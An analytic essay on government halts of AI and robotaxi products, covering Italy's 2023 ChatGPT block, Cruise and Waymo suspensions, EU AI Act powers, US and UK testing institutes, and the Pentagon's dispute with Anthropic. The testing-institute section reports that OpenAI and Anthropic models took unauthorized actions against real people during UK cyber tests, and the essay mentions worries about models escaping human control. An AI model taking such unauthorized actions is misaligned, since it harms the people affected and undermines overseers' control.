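On March 20, 2023, a data breach exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data with immediate effect, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante's president issued the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the board ratified it on April 8.

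The breach prompted the order, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) adds that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI offered it only to users over 13.

The order did not mention closing ChatGPT, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI therefore blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body.

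OpenAI and the Garante met by video on April 5. Six days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by April 30. It had to explain its use of personal data, let people object to that use, correct or delete false information about them, and ask users their age. It could keep training models on personal data if it relied on consent or "legitimate interest" as its legal basis instead of its contract with users. The other two conditions, an advertising campaign and a plan for stricter age checks, were due later. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

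The halt cost OpenAI very little. The company later complained, according to ThePrint, that a €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies revenue of under €1 million. Italian users lost more, though many could get around the block with software that hid their location. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days and then recovered. Their later study, with a larger sample, found mixed effects, with less experienced programmers producing slightly more without ChatGPT.

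Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called the order disproportionate, but he had little power to change it. Parliament elects the Garante's members for non-renewable seven-year terms, so politicians could not pressure them by threatening to block their reappointment.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month media campaign. A Rome court annulled both penalties on March 18, 2026, because the Garante no longer had authority over the case when it imposed them. Ireland's regulator had formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, even though it had lawfully opened the case a month earlier. PPC Land, a trade publication, noted that the ruling rested almost entirely on this procedural point. The ruling therefore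 did not settle whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

The ruling shows how a company can escape a strict regulator by setting up an office in another EU country, though it did not concern the 2023 halt. The Garante could still use an emergency procedure that lets national authorities act on their own territory for up to three months, which would have been long enough for the ChatGPT order. With that order, the Garante got most of the changes it wanted within a month, whereas the fine took 19 months to impose and was later struck down in court.

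### Cruise, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It had not detected her underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

Cruise left the dragging out of its written report to federal safety regulators. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a video call the morning after the crash. Employees tried to show regulators footage of the crash, but the part with the dragging failed to play. Cruise sent them the full video that day but never corrected its report.

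The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The main grounds in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Boeing had also kept evidence from its regulator, but that was not why the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

Accounts differ on how deliberate Cruise's omission was. A law firm's review found failures of leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials but no intent to deceive them, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to influence the official investigation, and paid $500,000.

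The DMV still let Cruise test cars in California with a safety driver, but within days the company grounded its driverless fleet everywhere (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other leaders and cut more than 900 of its 3,800 jobs (AP, 2023). Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion (Reuters, 2024, *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*).

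GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, and did not mention the suspension. Those reasons are believable, since Cruise had lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, before the DMV acted (Fortune, 2023). But a company losing over $200 million a month cannot wait long for a regulator to lift a suspension, so the DMV's order probably hastened the end of a business already in trouble. A leading lab with large computing bills and little spare cash could be vulnerable in the same way, even if officials meant the halt to be brief.

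General Motors and Cruise's employees bore most of the cost. San Francisco passengers could switch to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Waymo, November 2026

Cruise's collapse left Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in California, according to the California State Assembly. Suspending Waymo's permit would therefore have ended driverless service in the state. But in April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

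On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and a video of the incident spread widely. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety."

Waymo had already had a chance to fix the problem. After its cars entered construction zones in May, the DMV imposed restrictions and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the fault, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported that freeway rides resumed in late July. Three months later the cars were driving into construction zones again. A DMV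 spokesman told KQED that workers, vehicles and equipment were present in these zones.

Waymo replied that the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. According to company figures reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The IIHS cautions that such comparisons require many adjustments because companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, told Sataua that because Waymo constantly changes its software,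 its past miles are a less certain guide to how its current cars perform.

The DMV could be right despite Waymo's record, because a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still have a fault that endangers road crews. But the ban also creates a risk if passengers take human-driven cars on the freeway instead and those cars crash more often. The DMV has not published an estimate of either risk.

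The order was much narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo's cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and the company can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. But longer trips now take more time, and Waymo has lost some of its most useful routes. It had offered freeway rides in only five metropolitan areas and suspended them in all five, including those outside California, where the DMV has no authority. As of November 18, the DMV had given no date for lifting the restriction, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

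### Why these regulators acted

| Halted product | Time from incident to order | Existing power | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | 10 days | EU data protection law | Four weeks |
| Cruise's driverless cars in California | 22 days | State permit rules | Never lifted |
| Waymo's driverless freeway trips in California | 6 days | State permit rules | Still in force on November 18, 2026 |

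The Garante may have found OpenAI easier to halt because it was foreign. Italy had no comparable lab to protect, and few Italians' jobs depended on OpenAI. But this doesn't explain why Italy was the only EU country to block ChatGPT, since OpenAI was just as foreign to the others and the same law applied in all of them. It also doesn't explain what happened in California, where Cruise and Waymo both had their headquarters.

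Local harm explains the California cases better than the Italian order, which alleged privacy violations that were not specific to Italy. If a Waymo car had killed a road worker a week after the DMV learned of the Burlingame incident, everyone would have known which agency to blame. In the official's rule, that raises a, the share of the harm she answers for. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 11 months after the DMV, whose director he appoints, suspended Cruise. The same state government was willing to stop a dangerous car in San Francisco but reluctant to create new rules against a catastrophe that might happen anywhere.

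The explanation that best fits all three cases is that regulators used routine powers. The Garante had used the same power against TikTok in 2021 and against Replika, an American companion chatbot, two months before it acted on ChatGPT. Driverless cars need a permit in California, so the DMV could change or suspend one without a new legal theory, and the company then had to prove that its cars were safe. Beijing also easily froze robotaxi permits after the breakdown in Wuhan, but a US official who wants to stop a frontier model has no permit to suspend.

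Even so, officials might not use a power just because it is routine. In August 2023, California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid service in San Francisco despite the city's complaints that their cars were blocking emergency vehicles. About a week later, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck.

### The European Commission's power over models

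The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the Italian and Californian rules because it covers general-purpose models themselves, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the developer and can turn any promises the developer offers into binding commitments. The law calls these instructions "requests," but a company that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600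 million.

Developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have restricted or withdrawn any model so far. This is weak evidence of timidity, since it has had the power for only four months and an evaluation could easily take longer.

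Withdrawing a model from the EU would protect Europeans from its misuse there, but like any foreign ban, it would leave the lab free to keep training and using the model in the United States. European companies would lose a tool that their American competitors still had.

### US pressure on EU enforcement

The Trump administration has made it riskier for the EU to enforce its technology rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening controls on American technology companies. Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. That spring, American diplomats urged the European Commission to drop its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, voluntary commitments that help developers show they comply with the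 AI Act. The Commission published the code in July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory and to restrict their access to American chips. The chip restrictions could be especially effective because European AI companies depend on American chips. In December, after the EU fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million, US officials named European companies that might face retaliation, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's technology rules, from entering the United States, which showed that EU officials could face personal sanctions for decisions Washington disliked.

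American pressure has affected the timing of some decisions. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion fine against Google by a few days after its trade commissioner objected, reportedly because he feared disrupting a tariff deal. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, though large European companies had also been asking for a delay. The proposal kept the August 2026 start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

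The fines against Google and X show that the Commission will still punish American companies despite threats of retaliation. They are weaker evidence that it would order a frontier model withdrawn. A company can pay a fine and keep selling, whereas a withdrawal would remove a leading American product from a market of about 450 million people and give Washington a stronger reason to retaliate.

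## Government AI testing institutes under political control

Officials considering halting a frontier model need someone to test it first. Small government institutes do this work in the United States and Britain, but they cannot order a halt or compel a lab to hand over a model. They can only supply evidence to someone who might act on it. In the United States, that is ultimately the president, who also controls the institute. Since June 2026, his officials have kept much of its evidence from the public.

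### What the institutes do

The US institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs, often before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI's British counterpart, a directorate of the science ministry, has tested frontier models since November 2023.

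Some of the tests measure "uplift," the help a model gives users beyond what they already know. Scale AI built one such test, DualChem, with CAISI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they recognized it as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This is worrying, but it doesn't establish what level of danger is unacceptable, which Scale's head of policy said the government would have to decide.

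In the rule for halting, such tests help estimate p, the probability of danger, and H, the harm that a halt would avert. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 that summer because of its hacking skills would have averted little harm, since criminals could have downloaded GLM-5.2 instead.

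Testing can also make a halt unnecessary, because a lab that learns of a flaw before release can fix it quietly. OpenAI says its voluntary work with both institutes has improved security, and it lists joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse. However, the company has an interest in showing that voluntary testing is enough.

### From safety to security

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed less than the new name suggests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its tests since 2023 as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety."

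The American change went further. Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute's task was to "advance the science of AI safety." In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research (NIST, 2025). A few days earlier he had said that the government would check models but "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

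Under the current mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The page's title is the center's third name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence," and that some still have not.

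### The NSA and the publication stop

An executive order of June 2, 2026, assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to measure models' cyber capabilities. Their benchmarks are classified, whereas CAISI's mission statement covers unclassified tests. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. As a result, the NSA will probably do more of the work.

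A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Later that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross to ask that CAISI be free to publish as much as possible.

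CAISI has published some research since June, so the statement in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, that it has stopped publishing its research is too broad. In July, the center published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In December, NIST was inviting comments on its draft guidance for measuring uplift. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the two institutes' cyber tests, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, but *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that the assessment did not name the US models. In late 2024, by contrast, the two institutes had jointly published their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The gap in publication since June seems to cover mainly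 the newest American models, which are the ones a US official might have to halt.

There is a good argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers would help anyone who wanted to use it that way. The case for keeping the testing rules secret is weaker. On August 4 the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on its framework for evaluating models but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor reported fears in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for tests they knew little about.

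That same day the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests. It changed its testing procedures as a result, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The disclosure embarrassed both the institute and the labs, and British ministers could presumably have kept it quiet, because the institute is part of a government department. But if bad news about an American lab leads to a halt, they have less to lose than an American president.

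### Does a security focus help or hurt?

Critics of the shift to security think it sidelines safety findings. They expect officials to examine closely whether a terrorist could misuse a model, but to pay much less attention to whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. The phrase "demonstrable risks" gives this fear some support, because a tester can demonstrate that a model writes working attack code but may be unable to demonstrate that a future model will escape human control until one does. A center that waited for such a demonstration would repeat the FAA's mistake of requiring proof of danger before acting. Critics quoted by ABC News also worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry.

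The more hopeful reading is that security work gives testers clearances, access to labs and the attention of people with power. A safety institute that nobody in the White House trusts can publish excellent reports without changing anything. Budd agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes a statement that described the 2025 renaming as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission." Since then, CAISI has signed agreements with more of the leading labs.

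The British case suggests that security and safety need not conflict. After its renaming, the institute kept publishing research on subjects well outside the usual idea of security, such as how chatbots persuade people, and reported models' misbehavior in its own tests. CAISI may be doing equally good work, but outsiders can't tell. The problem in Washington therefore has more to do with who decides what to publish than with the word "security". A secret finding could still lead to a halt if it reached the president and he took it seriously.

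### How a president controls a regulator

A president can influence an agency by choosing its head. In April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the center still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP also reported that some people thought this arrangement might bring the center more prominence and money.

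CAISI would benefit from more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget and less than Public First spent on a single New York primary. The president can use budget cuts to control CAISI without disputing any particular finding. After reports of staff cuts at the institute in February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the savings would be "trivial."

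Since the Reagan administration, a White House office has reviewed most agencies' major regulations before they take effect, and in February 2025 Trump extended this review to independent agencies. CAISI issues only voluntary guidance, so the review would matter more to a future AI regulator that could issue binding rules for companies.

The president's strongest control over an agency is the power to fire its leaders. For 90 years Congress could protect members of some commissions from being fired without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission. Its 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf.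 The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that he can now probably fire members of dozens of other commissions without such a reason too.

But in a separate case that day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition." Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get an exception. A new AI regulator could hardly claim such a tradition. The Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and an order to halt a lab's model would surely count. Congress therefore probably cannot give members of an American AI regulator the job security that members of Italy's Garante have. It is less clear whether Congress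 could protect a board that only tested models and published the results.

Congress can still shape how an agency decides, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it could do so by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. A rule that required agency members of both parties to agree to a halt could block a president who wanted to punish a lab he disliked, but it could not force a reluctant president's appointees to halt a dangerous model.

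### The cost and the control in one office

A president answers to voters for growth, jobs and the competition with China, so he bears a large share, b, of the cost of a halt. He also chooses who runs the tests, how much money the testers have and who sees the results. The main reason to want an independent official is that b would be smaller for that person.

Control over publication also affects a, the share of the harm the president answers for. Suppose CAISI publicly warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the government did nothing. After an attack, everyone would know whom to blame. If the warning had been secret, the president could more easily say that nobody had seen the danger coming. No public evidence suggests that the White House stopped the reports for this reason, but stopping them makes inaction safer for officials whatever the motive.

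Secrecy can encourage unjustified halts too. A president feuding with a lab could cite classified test results against it, and neither the lab's customers nor rival experts could check them. Presidential control does allow faster action, because a president convinced of a danger can act without first persuading an independent board. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic shows that an administration that controls the testers will not always shield the labs.

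### Proposals for an independent regulator

Some proposals would strengthen the testers without changing who can order a halt. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish but would not by itself protect the director's job. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund outside evaluators, because labs now either test their own models or pick the company that does.

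Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further on July 14 by calling for a US-led, industry-funded body to test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Testing could be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis argued that the emergency restrictions on Anthropic's models had shown the need for predictable procedures, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

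His model was partly the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokers that polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a similar AI regulator that would report to the SEC. A White House official said the administration was considering several proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, proposes an office of its own.

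Requiring models to pass a test before release would change the politics of a halt more than better funding for CAISI would. At present, an official has to take a product away from a company. With a required test, a model would stay off the market until it passed, much as a driverless car stays off California's roads without a permit, and nobody would have to sign a halt order. But the test would not stop a lab from training a model or using it internally.

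Industry funding would free the regulator from the president's budget and let it pay salaries closer to the labs', but it would also make the regulator depend on the companies it tests. Stigler would have expected leading labs to favor expensive tests that new competitors could not afford, and Hassabis runs a leading lab. His proposal may still be good, but much would depend on who writes the tests and sets the fees.

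The regulator would also not be fully independent of the president. After *Slaughter*, he can probably fire the SEC commissioners to whom Bessent's version would report. A private regulator may also not be able to act alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI regulator built the same way might need the SEC's approval before it could shut a lab out of the market.

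## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the case for government seizure

In early 2026 the Trump administration moved against Anthropic, a leading AI lab, without relying on any test of whether its models were dangerous. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop two limits on military use of Claude, its main model. When Anthropic refused, officials tried to cut it off from the whole federal government and every defense contractor. Invoking national security made it easier to act against an American company, but officials did so to compel and punish Anthropic, not to make a model safer.

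### Two limits on military use

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and fire without a human decision. These prohibitions were only contract terms, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

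In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

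On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the company is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

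Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited a legal authority.

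The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### What the designation forbids

Congress wrote the laws on supply-chain risk to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. Hegseth used two of them.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
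|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude a supplier from work on national-security systems | Bar the supplier from its contracts, and from subcontracts for its work |
| Main safeguard | Written findings and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier, which an agency may delay if the need is urgent |
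| Result in court | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Upheld (September 25, 2026); rehearing requested |

Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor from using Claude for business unrelated to its Pentagon work, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had no basis in statute. A designation also leaves the company free to train models and sell them to the public, so it is not a halt order, although losing the government as a customer can be very expensive.

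Companies often react more strongly than the law requires. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and the company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. After the Pentagon won in court in September, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

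### Two courts, two answers

On March 9, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because Congress assigned challenges under the two laws to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures on March 26, less than a month after Trump's post, and in August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticizing them in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

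Much of Lin's reasoning concerned whether the government's stated reasons were a pretext. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that the danger was a "poisoned" update, which many software suppliers could deliver. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had not explained why it could not simply stop buying Claude, which she left it free to do.

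The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

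The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies partly on Claude's past refusals of government users' requests. It also mentions a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Anthropic can change Claude's behavior in each new version, and the majority held that this could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

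Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. I think they have the better argument, since the statute's other verbs include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce." Almost every software company updates its products and restricts their use, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon designate nearly any of them.

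The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The courts disagree more about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. That explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a defense contractor from using it for unrelated work.

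On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures.

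### Why acting against Anthropic was cheap

The dispute suggests that fear of losing to China will not always protect a leading lab. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and still tried to drive the company out of the defense industry. He could risk losing Claude because, as he told Amodei, the Pentagon had many other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Competition between labs lowered the cost of acting, which is C in the official's rule.

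Trump and Hegseth may also have gained politically from the fight. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," and if he expected applause for hurting it, the political cost of doing so was negative for him. Trade associations, retired military officers and 149 former judges backed Anthropic in court, but their opposition did not make the administration withdraw.

The best argument for calling this a safety measure is that a model that refuses an order during a battle could get soldiers killed. The Pentagon could have addressed that danger by buying a different model, but it preferred that Anthropic permit uses for which the company thought Claude too unreliable. Officials also soon stopped treating the company as a saboteur. In April they discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

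Courts could show the same deference to an official with evidence of a real danger. But the designation laws govern what the government buys, so they would not help her stop a training run. A judge who remembered Michael's memo might also be harder to persuade.

### Legal routes to directing or taking over a lab

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to increase factory output. The act lets the president make a company accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before others. It is therefore better suited to getting more from an AI lab than to making one stop. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, and no court has decided whether it can override an AI company's terms of use.

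The government might have succeeded in demanding the existing Claude without its two contractual limits, although Anthropic could have cited regulations that let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The government would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic train a new version without safeguards, because the company does not sell such a product and could argue that the order compelled its engineers' speech.

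Emergency economic powers apply more readily to foreigners than to Americans. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block a lab's foreign dealings in a declared emergency. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only if it belongs to foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the justices would also resist its use to run an American company.

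Contracts let the government influence companies even when there is no emergency. It can refuse to do business with a company that doesn't allow "any lawful use" of its products, or it can buy part of the company. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and it had already obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto some decisions. Courts have less reason to interfere when a company has agreed to the terms, though Lin's ruling suggests that the government may not punish a company for criticizing them.

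Outright seizure is much harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the government in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. He found that no statute authorized the seizure and that being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to keep the mills running.

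Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence has become the usual guide to such cases. Under his test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. A president who seized an AI lab today would be in a weak position under this test. In 1952 the Defense Production Act still gave the president a power to requisition property, which Truman had not used, but Congress let it lapse the following year.

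A surviving clause of the Military Selective Service Act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, provided the government pays fair compensation. But the clause covers "articles or materials," and a court might decide that a chatbot is neither.

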